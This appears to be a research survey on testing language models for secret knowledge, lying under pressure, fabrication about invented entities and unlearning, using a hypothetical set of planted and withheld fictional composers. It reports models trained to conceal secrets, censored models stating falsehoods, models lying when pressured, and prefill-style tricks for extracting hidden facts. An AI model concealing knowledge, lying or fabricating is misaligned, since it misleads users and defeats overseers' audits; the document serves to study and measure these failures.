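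The models mostly refused when asked directly. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant had the model write the user's next message, since training had taught only the assistant to hide the secret. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the hidden instructions and on gender, where guessing would be right half the time. Nearly every method did badly on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Results improved when the researchers combined the same methods with a request for the word in another language.

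Methods that read the model's hidden states helped less. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its hidden states may contain no sign of the secret. In an earlier version of the work, these methods looked far better on the secret word because the training data contained little else, which left traces of the secret throughout the hidden states. The advantage shrank when the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation. A team that plants facts in a short, narrow round of training could overestimate these methods for the same reason.

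#### Censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied concealment they had not created. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 such subjects, selected the 100 that the larger of two Qwen3 models answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the test. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers to these questions and had another model check them. To score a model, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

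The smaller Qwen3 model's answers included 26 percent of the facts when it was asked normally, and 73 percent after further training on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have learned them or been able to guess them.

Two methods that needed fewer resources also worked well. One dropped the usual chat format and put the question in a document for the model to continue, in which an unbiased AI corrects a censored one. The other put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the censored question. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Honest content in the prompt was only part of the reason, since filling the prompt with random conversation helped too. The models could also judge their own answers. When a Qwen3 model was asked to fact-check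 its own answer, presented as another model's work, it did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason did not significantly change their honesty, although reasoning is one of the best aids to ordinary recall. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on the gender secret, made the answers less honest than asking normally. No method removed all the falsehoods.

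The 73 percent is a share of the facts that GPT-4.1 mini supplied, and nobody knows how many of those the Qwen3 model had learned. The other 27 percent may be facts that it was still concealing or facts that it never had. Some of the 73 percent may also be guesses, since one of the listed facts, that people remember the Tiananmen protests with candles, would be easy to guess. Planting fictional facts in the training data would give a known total, and testing the model on similar facts left out of the data would measure how often it guesses correctly.

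### A certificate has to name its methods

A test can support a claim of ignorance only for the questions and methods tried. Suppose plain questions recover the birthplaces of 60 out of 100 planted composers, letting the model reason recovers another 15, and a probe recovers another 10. The miss rate is 40 percent with plain questions alone and 15 percent with all three methods. The model may have forgotten the last 15 birthplaces, or it may hold them in a form that none of the three methods detects. A better method could later show which, so the certificate should list its methods and how many planted composers each one recovered.

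Withheld composers are the exception if their file stayed sealed, because the random draw already limits how well any method can do. The list matters when the file may have leaked or when the claim is about a real fact.

The 85 percent in this example comes from a model that nobody trained to hide its composers. The figure may not apply to a model trained to conceal, because the two fail for different reasons. Reasoning helps when a fact is hard to retrieve, but it did almost nothing against censorship. Results don't carry over reliably even between two kinds of concealment, as the trick with the user's next message shows.

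A team with access to training could measure how much each method's recovery drops when a model is trained to conceal what it knows. It could train the model to deny all knowledge of half the planted composers and, to keep the comparison fair, half the withheld ones. This training would use only the composers' names, never their birthplaces. The team would then run every method on all four groups and compare recovery for the planted composers the model was trained to deny with recovery for the other planted composers.

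That figure would still describe only one kind of concealment. Cywiński and colleagues trained secrets into their models in a single round, and they warn that secrets that emerge over many stages of training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. It is somewhat reassuring that simple methods worked on the censored models, where a company had put in the concealment for its own purposes. But Casademunt and colleagues note that this censorship may just be weak, and a developer who wanted to defeat an audit could train against the published methods. Where concealment is a real possibility, the recovery rate for openly planted composers is probably best treated as an upper limit on what the same test would find.

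## Testing honesty with entities the model cannot know

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Odrin Kessavel was born, and it answers "Linz". Whether that answer is dishonest depends on what the model knows. If Kessavel is a withheld composer, the model has fabricated a birthplace. If he is a planted composer whose biography gives Graz, the model may have misremembered the town, or it may know the right one and be lying. Similarly, "I don't know" would be correct for a withheld composer but over-cautious for a planted one whose birthplace the model can recall.

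| Answer | The model can recall the town | The model has no information |
|---|---|---|
| The right town | Honest answer | Lucky guess |
| Another town | Lie or slip | Fabrication |
| "I don't know" | Over-caution or concealment | Honest abstention |

An evaluator who asks about real people can see what the model answers but has to guess whether it knows the answer. The model cannot know about the withheld composers as long as their file stays sealed. Once the model has shown that it can recall a planted composer's town, the evaluator can count that town as something the model knows.

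The table compares each answer with what the model could have learned, not with the facts about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in the same way, as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it is out of date but not hallucinating. By this definition, a model that repeats a planted composer's birthplace isn't hallucinating either, even though the composer never existed.

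### Establishing what a model believes

A test for lying has to establish what the model believes as well as what it says under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples built around checkable propositions, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a role as a company's spokesperson. The evaluator also asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply.

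If the model's neutral answers agree, they count as its belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If they disagree, or show that the model doesn't know, the example is labelled "no belief" and can't count as a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time.

The method measures honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples, 27 percent, and Grok 2 on the largest, 63 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before.

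The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasion and ignorance both raise it. A model with no consistent beliefs would get a perfect score. The test also assumes that neutral answers reflect what the model believes. The censored Qwen3 models often answered ordinary questions with falsehoods, and a test like this could record those falsehoods as their beliefs.

#### When a contradiction is not a lie

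Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that many apparent lies turned out not to be lies when reviewed. They collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models in 12 settings, some taken from MASK. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the right answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed. In one setting, which tested whether a model judges a message differently when told it wrote the message, 46 percent changed.

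Some of the contradictions were probably due to chance. A hint about which answer the user prefers can change a model's answer in either direction, and the original labels counted every change towards the hint as sycophancy. In other cases, the pressure prompt may have changed what the model believed. For example, a model playing a company spokesperson may treat the company's version of a product recall as true while in that role.

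A model may also be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In one experiment, researchers showed models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong one. Models that followed the star often justified their choice with an argument about the subject and never mentioned the star. These explanations were false, but the part of the model that produced them may have had no information about the star's effect.

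Hopkins and colleagues used these labels to train models to detect their own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. They suspect the detectors learned what each setting looked like. They also say even their best labels are hard to trust, and a review by GPT-5 only relies on another model's judgment.

Using composers withheld from training avoids one part of this problem. A model with no information about a composer such as Kessavel can't lie about his birthplace, however much pressure the evaluator applies, so a specific answer is a fabrication. Such an answer may still misrepresent how much the model knows, as Qwen3 14B's confident answers about obscure Polish entities did.

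### Asking about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen's PHANTOMBENCH tests for fabrication with 62,411 invented concepts that have no match in Dolma, the open corpus they searched. Nearly 37,000 are technical terms, made by replacing half the words in real medical, scientific and legal terms, sometimes with blends of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". The rest are names of events, places and creative works, made by joining a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner".

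The main questions are whether the thing exists, what it means, when it dates from, and where it comes from or took place. Any answer other than an abstention counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate for these concepts measures how often the model fabricates an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers as abstentions or hallucinations. On a sample of 120, it agreed with human annotators at least as often as they agreed with one another.

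Jung and Gonen ran six core models on the whole benchmark and the rest on parts of it. The core models had an average rate of 16.2 percent when asked whether the concept existed and 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. Rates varied far more between models, from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 33.9 percent for Mistral 7B and 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the models answered without abstaining, for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

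| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

GPT-OSS almost never fabricates when asked only whether a fictional term exists. When a question assumes the term exists, as "Where was Odrin Kessavel born?" does, the model usually answers as if it were real. An evaluator who asked only about existence would therefore underestimate how often the model fabricates. Questions about how a term got its name or what it is used for produced more fabrication than questions about dates and places, perhaps because almost any plausible answer will fit.

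Larger models did not always fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion, going from 16 to 43 percent on questions about where a named thing was. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma fabricated about medical terms 47 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the general model, but a legal version of Mistral fabricated about legal terms 90 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the general model. Most of these models are small, and all are older than today's leading systems, so the pattern across questions is probably more informative than the rates.

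#### Models that abstain about everything

A model can get a low fabrication rate by declining to answer most questions. To check for this, Jung and Gonen also asked models about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on the real ones. Some of their success on invented concepts may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain.

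Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to test because the evaluator often lacks a reliable answer. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates for rare real concepts (those appearing at most 15 times in Dolma) and at 0.322 with rates for common ones.

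This is reasonable evidence that if a model fabricates about "Battle for Wagner", it will also fabricate about obscure battles that did happen. But the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they are not independent. The correlation could also be perfect even if every model abstained 30 percentage points less often on rare concepts than on invented ones. An evaluator can therefore use the invented concepts to rank models, but not to estimate how often a model will fabricate about rare diseases.

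Abstentions can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23 replies, 11 contained something false or nonexistent. They also counted a reply as an abstention if the model declined to give a detail, such as the date of a battle, but wrote as though the battle had happened. A team that tests models on composers should score these replies separately, because a user who reads that Kessavel's birthplace is "not well documented" will conclude that Kessavel existed.

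#### Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions

HalluLens asks about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, to test whether a model abstains when it should. It also includes questions from Wikipedia that a model should answer, because Bang and colleagues assume that most leading models trained on Wikipedia. They generate new questions for every evaluation, so a developer can't train on the test in advance. The assumption about Wikipedia is the test's weak point, because a model may have trained on an article but be unable to recall the fact, and the test would then mark an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

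Each of UnknownBench's three parts matches answerable with unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on a false premise, ask about a concept with an invented name, or are ordinary questions in which an invented word has replaced a noun. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test a way of reducing fabrication. Developers often turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on sample answers. If these contain facts the model never learned, the training teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know. Becker and colleagues tested which claims in the sample answers their raw model could recall, deleted the others, and trained it on what was left.

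For questions about invented concepts, the model refused 66 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 44 percent with ordinary training. But the published figures imply that it also refused about 27 percent of the answerable ones, up from 12 percent. In the part with replaced nouns, correct refusals rose from 51 to 79 percent and mistaken refusals from about 24 to 47 percent. Reporting only the correct refusals would make a more cautious model look much more honest.

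Some of those "mistaken" refusals may have been honest, because UnknownBench, like HalluLens, does not establish that the model knows the answers to its answerable questions. The planted composers are meant to establish this.

### Problems with invented names

Some invented names, such as PHANTOMBENCH's "levamisole dermatitis", are descriptions that a model can interpret without making anything up. A question about a person's birthplace mostly avoids this problem, because a model cannot work out a town from the name "Odrin Kessavel".

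Other names look obviously fake. A model might abstain about "entermolecule chemistry" because the word is odd, but fabricate details about an obscure composer with an ordinary name. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" in their pressure prompts because these could make a prompt look like a test. The random draw makes the planted and withheld composers' names equally odd on average. But if the model abstains about both groups, the names may be the reason, and the team should try more ordinary ones.

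The opposite problem arises when a model takes an invented name for a real one and the researchers remove it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, needed a list of real, fictional and made-up entities to study how training changes a model's beliefs. They searched the web for each made-up name and found no match. Then they asked two models whether each entity was real, and dropped five of 156 because Llama 3.3 70B judged them wrongly. Four of the five were made up. Dropping them made sense for a study that needed a clean baseline for measuring change, but in an honesty test it would remove the errors that researchers are looking for. Four mistakes on about 50 made-up names is an error rate of roughly 8 percent, which the filter would reduce to zero.

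#### How planting can affect the withheld group

Nutter and colleagues' main result is a more serious problem for the composers. Researchers often plant facts by training a finished chat model on synthetic documents. Nutter and colleagues found that this also makes the model treat unrelated invented things as real, an effect they call reality drift. They asked Qwen3 14B questions such as "Is Tyrell Corporation real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Before training, the model assigned a 3 percent probability to the company, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. After training on unrelated documents, that probability averaged 53 percent. The gap in this probability between real and made-up entities fell from 87 percentage points to 31.

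Planting composers this way might therefore be partly why a model fabricates birthplaces for withheld composers. Nutter and colleagues measured whether a model calls something real, not whether it makes up facts about it, but the first probably makes the second more likely. When they added the documents before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, belief in made-up entities was only 5 points higher afterward than in a comparison model.

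The team can check more simply by asking the model the same questions about withheld composers before and after planting the others, since measuring fabrication doesn't require any planting. If fabrication rises from 8 to 20 percent, only the 8 percent figure describes the developer's model, because the 20 percent comes from the copy the team altered.

Web search can hide a model's tendency to fabricate. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstained about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. That helps users, but the test then measures the search as well as the model. A search for a rare real disease may return a few poor matches, and the model may still fabricate an answer. Hospitals and government agencies may also have to run models without search for privacy or security reasons.

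### Hallucination rates based on real questions

The most widely quoted hallucination rates come from real questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

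In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the denominator differs between models. Two models that each give 200 wrong answers to the same 1,000 questions can therefore have different rates. A model that gets 600 right and abstains on 200 has a rate of 50 percent, while one that gets 200 right and abstains on 600 has a rate of 25 percent.

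The rate captures a difference in behaviour that accuracy misses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The other got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. Their rates would be 33 and 99 percent by Artificial Analysis' formula.

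A wrong answer to a real question doesn't show that the model had no information. The model may have confused two people or repeated a mistake from its training data. Some right answers will also be lucky guesses, which the formula leaves out. With withheld composers, every model gets the same 100 questions and has no information about any of them, so the rates can be compared and each specific answer is a fabrication.

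Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports related measures. On factual questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. The card has headings for factual hallucinations and for MASK but none specifically for invented entities.

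Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists a separate test of false premises, which comes closer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, reports that the model scored 80 percent on this test, compared with 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best. A question about a withheld composer tests how a model responds when it knows nothing about the subject. A question with a false premise, however, can be about something familiar, such as a prize that a famous scientist never won, and then it tests whether the model uses what it knows to correct the user.

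### Using planted and withheld composers in one test

The team can measure fabrication and lying together. It starts by asking neutral questions about all 200 composers, several times each and with search turned off. Suppose the model gives a specific birthplace for 20 of the 100 withheld composers and abstains on the other 80. Then

fabrication rate = 20 / 100 = 20 percent

If a model fabricates answers about 20 of 100 composers, the 95 percent confidence interval for its fabrication rate runs from about 13 to 29 percent. Chance alone should make an average of only 0.2 of those 20 answers right, so several right answers would point to a leak.

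Suppose the model also recalls the birthplaces of 90 of the 100 planted composers. This shows that the low number of answers about withheld composers doesn't come from a general habit of abstaining. It also gives the team 90 facts that the model demonstrably has. The team now asks about those 90 again with a reason to say something false. A prompt might cast the model as a guide for a rival town's tourist office, which would like to claim the composer as its own. If the model denies the planted birthplace for nine of them,

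denial rate = 9 / 90 = 10 percent

with an interval of about 5 to 18 percent. The other ten planted composers don't count here, because a wrong answer about them could be an ordinary error.

Hopkins and colleagues' experience suggests asking the neutral questions again as a control. If the model gives a wrong town for two of the 90 without pressure, about two of the nine denials are probably random variation, and pressure accounts for the other seven.

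The pressure prompt must not contain evidence about the birthplace, a rule that Ren and colleagues also followed. This rule matters more for planted composers than for well-known facts. A model has trained on millions of documents that mention Paris but perhaps only 50 that mention Kessavel, so a user who insists that he came from Linz could reasonably change its belief.

A third figure measures over-caution. Suppose the model abstained on seven of the ten planted composers it didn't recall and gave a wrong town for the other three. The team then asks it to choose the most likely of the 100 towns for each of those seven, and it gets five right. Random guessing would get 0.07 right on average, so the model almost certainly had information about most of the five but abstained anyway. Counting all five as over-cautious gives a rate of five out of about 95 known facts, or 5 percent. The team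 can't use the same forced question to measure fabrication, because they would be asking the model to guess and then penalising it for guessing.

Some replies don't fit these categories. "Perhaps Vienna, but I'm not sure" names a town but admits doubt, so the team should decide in advance how to count it. If the model has just recalled Graz and then says under pressure that it has never heard of Kessavel, that is a false claim about its own knowledge. MASK would probably class the reply as evasion, since the model hasn't stated a false birthplace, but the team can show that the claim is untrue.

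The answer "There is no such composer" is harder to score. It happens to be true of every withheld composer, so it counts as correct on a test with invented entities. But a model that has no information about Kessavel can't tell whether he is invented or merely obscure, and the same confident denial would be wrong about a real composer missing from the training data. "I have no information about him" is the better answer, and the team can report the two answers separately.

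### Whether repeating a planted fiction is honest

All of this assumes that a model which names Graz as Kessavel's birthplace in some sense believes it. The statement is false because Kessavel is fictional. MASK defines a belief as an answer that stays consistent under neutral questioning, so by its definitions the model is inaccurate but honest.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a model deeply believes a planted fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the falsehood in an unaltered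 model's instructions and with editing a model's parameters directly.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the claim by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claim throughout, while direct editing worked poorly in all the tests. The model that had only read the claim in its instructions used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, so its earlier answers look more like compliance than belief.

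Plausibility made a large difference. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. When the researchers asked it to find errors in a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It is hard to say which answer reflected the model's belief, so whether the other was a lie depends on which question an evaluator treats as neutral.

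The researchers also planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes on its hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that even a successful probe would not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe could be responding to a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does.

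An invented composer's birthplace resembles the claims the probes missed, because nothing else in the training data contradicts it. A model that repeats the birthplace is therefore probably as sincere as it is about an obscure real composer, and denying it under pressure is as good an example of lying as these tests can provide. But forty thousand documents about one fact is far more than any composer gets, so the team should check how deeply its own model holds the birthplaces. It could ask the model which town should put up a plaque to Kessavel, or warn it that some of its training was false and then repeat the neutral question. If four of the nine denied birthplaces also disappear from its answers after that warning, the model may have given up a weakly held belief in those four cases, and the other five are better candidates for lies.

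## Checking claims that a model has unlearned something

Suppose the team now wants its model to forget ten of the 100 planted composers. Their biographies are the forget set, the data that the model should unlearn. The other 90 are the retain set, whose effects the team wants to keep. Because the model has trained on both sets, the team can certify that it doesn't know the ten composers only by testing it.

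The tests need to compare the model with one that never trained on the biographies. If the model used to name nine of the ten birthplaces and now names none, it may have forgotten them, or it may have learned to avoid the right answers. Suppose someone ranks the 100 towns by the probability the model gives them for each composer, and the right town comes last all ten times. That ranking would reveal the towns as surely as if they had come first. In the comparison model's rankings, the right town could appear anywhere.

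Researchers compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the forget set. The reference model's answers show how often a model with no information about the ten composers guesses right, abstains or fabricates. Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually add invented facts to a finished model by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. They can then produce the reference model by repeating only that round without the forget set.

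### TOFU's invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known unlearning benchmark, uses 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. In a trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 chose the details itself, and it gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. For the final version, the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations beforehand, and took words for the titles from real books.

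The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, on all 200 fictional authors. Llama's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 36 percent before this training and 98 percent afterwards. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions) and behave like a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. GPT-4 rewords the right answer and writes five wrong ones in the same form. One right answer gives the invented Carmen Montenegro's main genre as historical fiction, and a wrong one gives it as romance. Then

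truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the reworded right answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model favours the right answer. The rewording is there because fine-tuning makes the exact wording in the training data unusually probable.

The benchmark compares all the truth ratios from the unlearned model with all those from the reference model. For each model, one can draw a curve showing what share of its ratios lie at or below any given value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds D, the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions per model, this p-value is approximately

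p = 2 × e^(−n × D²)

when p is small. Maini and colleagues call the p-value "forget quality" and interpret a high one as strong forgetting. They report it alongside a separate score for usefulness, which combines nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and the world.

Four simple unlearning methods were tested. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making its answers less probable. Two others combine this with steps to preserve performance on the retain set, and the fourth trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. With two fictional authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors, some did, but by then the models had become almost useless. One model answered a question about an author's future plans with a string of repeated words.

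### What a high p-value leaves open

A low p-value is good evidence that two models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference, possibly because there were too few questions. Suppose the largest gap between the curves is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With 400 questions, the p-value is about 0.04, so the model fails at the usual 5 percent level. The p-value rises to 0.27 with 200 questions and 0.99 with 40.

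*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for a newer method on the two-author task and describes this as close to the upper bound of 1.0. But forget quality is a p-value, and on the task's 40 questions a p-value of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1, which would count as a failure on the 20-author task.

To show that two models are nearly the same, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then show that the true gap is smaller. Under a standard, cautious bound, if the observed gap is 0.1 on 400 questions, the true gap could be as large as 0.25 at 95 percent confidence. On 40 questions, it could be as large as 0.57. The bound also assumes that the questions are independent, but the 40 questions concern only two authors, so the true gap could be even larger.

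A model can also fail the test without knowing anything about the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues compared their reference models with the original Llama 2, which had not trained on any of the invented authors. The p-value was 0.17 with two forgotten authors, 0.03 with ten and 0.003 with 20. The difference is probably because the reference models had picked up the style of the questions and answers from the retained authors, and Llama 2 had not.

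Maini and colleagues point out that a model that writes gibberish may pass their test, because it may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities, but a model with random parameters clearly failed. Cho, Hwang and colleagues add, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, that forget quality depends heavily on which answers the evaluator compares. They argue for comparing everything the two models might say. Questions about the composers partly avoid this problem, because the wrong answers are the other 99 towns on the list.

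### Unlearning biographies from pretraining

TOFU's models learn about its fictional authors only during fine-tuning. Hubble inserts invented biographies during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. It also includes matching models trained without the inserted text, which can serve as reference models.

Wei and colleagues used these pairs to test three unlearning methods on their largest model. They took biographies and book passages they had inserted 256 times and split each group in half. The model was meant to forget one half and keep the other. A successful method would make the model match the other model in its pair on the half it was meant to forget, without changing how it behaved on anything else.

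All three methods made the model forget the chosen texts, but they also damaged its memory of the half it was meant to keep, even though the researchers searched over many settings for each method. The two halves had the same format and the same number of copies, so the methods had apparently suppressed a whole kind of text rather than removing particular people. The first runs used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Using the texts to be kept instead did not change the general pattern, and two of the methods did worse.

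An evaluator who checked only general knowledge would have missed much of this damage. For the composers, the team has to check that the model can still recall the 90 that the team wanted to keep. Texts inserted 256 times are also a demanding test, and a model might forget a biography inserted four times more cleanly.

### Testing the tests

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether common measures of unlearning can detect knowledge. They trained 30 small models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and 30 more on similar material without those facts. They then calculated how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups.

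The truth ratio did best, with an AUC of 0.95. Simple membership attacks scored up to 0.93. The overlap between the model's answer and the right one, a very common measure, scored only 0.79.

None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so a good score shows that a measure can recognise ordinary knowledge and ordinary ignorance. It may still miss knowledge that unlearning has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore took about 400 models that had gone through unlearning and, for each measure, kept those that it judged to have forgotten and that were still useful. They trained these models on the forgotten facts again and calculated

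robustness = change in the reference model's score / change in the unlearned model's score

with a maximum of 1. If the facts are really gone, an unlearned model should need about as much training to learn them as the reference model does. The truth ratio scored 0.43, so by that measure the unlearned models regained the facts roughly twice as fast. Many of them had probably never lost the facts completely.

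The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. It had an AUC of 0.92 and a robustness to retraining of 0.68. It was also robust when the researchers stored the models' parameters with less precision, a harmless change that can bring back facts a model appeared to have forgotten. The membership attack based on loss had a high AUC but scored 0.48 for robustness to this change.

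Forgetting too much can also count against a method. Gradient difference, one of TOFU's original methods, ranked first for forgetting with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but the reference model scored only 0.31. On a privacy score that compares an unlearned model with the reference model, gradient difference got 0.003.

#### Benchmarks that a keyword filter can pass

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the questions in these benchmarks are too predictable. They solved TOFU's question-answering task almost perfectly without changing the model, using a filter that replaced the answer with a refusal whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or the answer. The filter missed only one question about a forgotten author, where just the last name appeared, and it replaced no answers about retained authors.

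Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always refuses is easy to tell apart from TOFU's reference model, which doesn't refuse. TOFU's defenders could therefore reply that this filter fails the benchmark's real standard. But many papers report simpler scores, which can't distinguish a filter from forgetting.

Thaker and colleagues found failures in other methods by asking a more realistic question, which combined an author the model was meant to forget with one it was meant to retain. The reference model made up an answer about the first and correctly named the second. A model trained to say that it didn't know refused the whole question. Another method, which uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten authors, let this one through, and the model named both authors correctly. Over many such pairs, both methods did much worse on the retained authors than on questions about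 those authors alone.

The researchers found a similar weakness with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions meant as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU, a method introduced with that benchmark, scrambles a model's internal activity on text about those subjects. The researchers took ordinary questions that the model was meant to keep answering and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, but the unlearned model had learned to react to the inserted term, and its accuracy fell to near chance. The original model generally did slightly better than before.

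Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent used separate sets of questions to test what a model should forget and what it should retain. Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's creators, acknowledge considerable criticism of existing evaluations. They address part of it by checking the measures, but they still use TOFU's questions, each of which concerns a single author.

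Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, showed that rewording the questions, or putting five examples before them, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. That data can't have taught the models the missing facts, so the models must still have contained them.

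### Hidden facts and removed facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a test. They count a fact as removed if the model's parameters would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. If the biography had placed Kessavel in Linz instead of Graz, the unlearned model should show no trace of the change. A withheld composer's birthplace meets this condition automatically as long as the file stays sealed.

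To test whether a method has met it, Deeb and Roger start with facts that don't help anyone guess one another. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths and ask about the remaining fifth. Retraining can undo a general habit of withholding the answers, but it can't teach the model the facts in the last fifth. The team could do the same by unlearning all 100 planted composers, retraining the model on 80 of them and asking about the other 20. They summarise the result as

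recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the last fifth.

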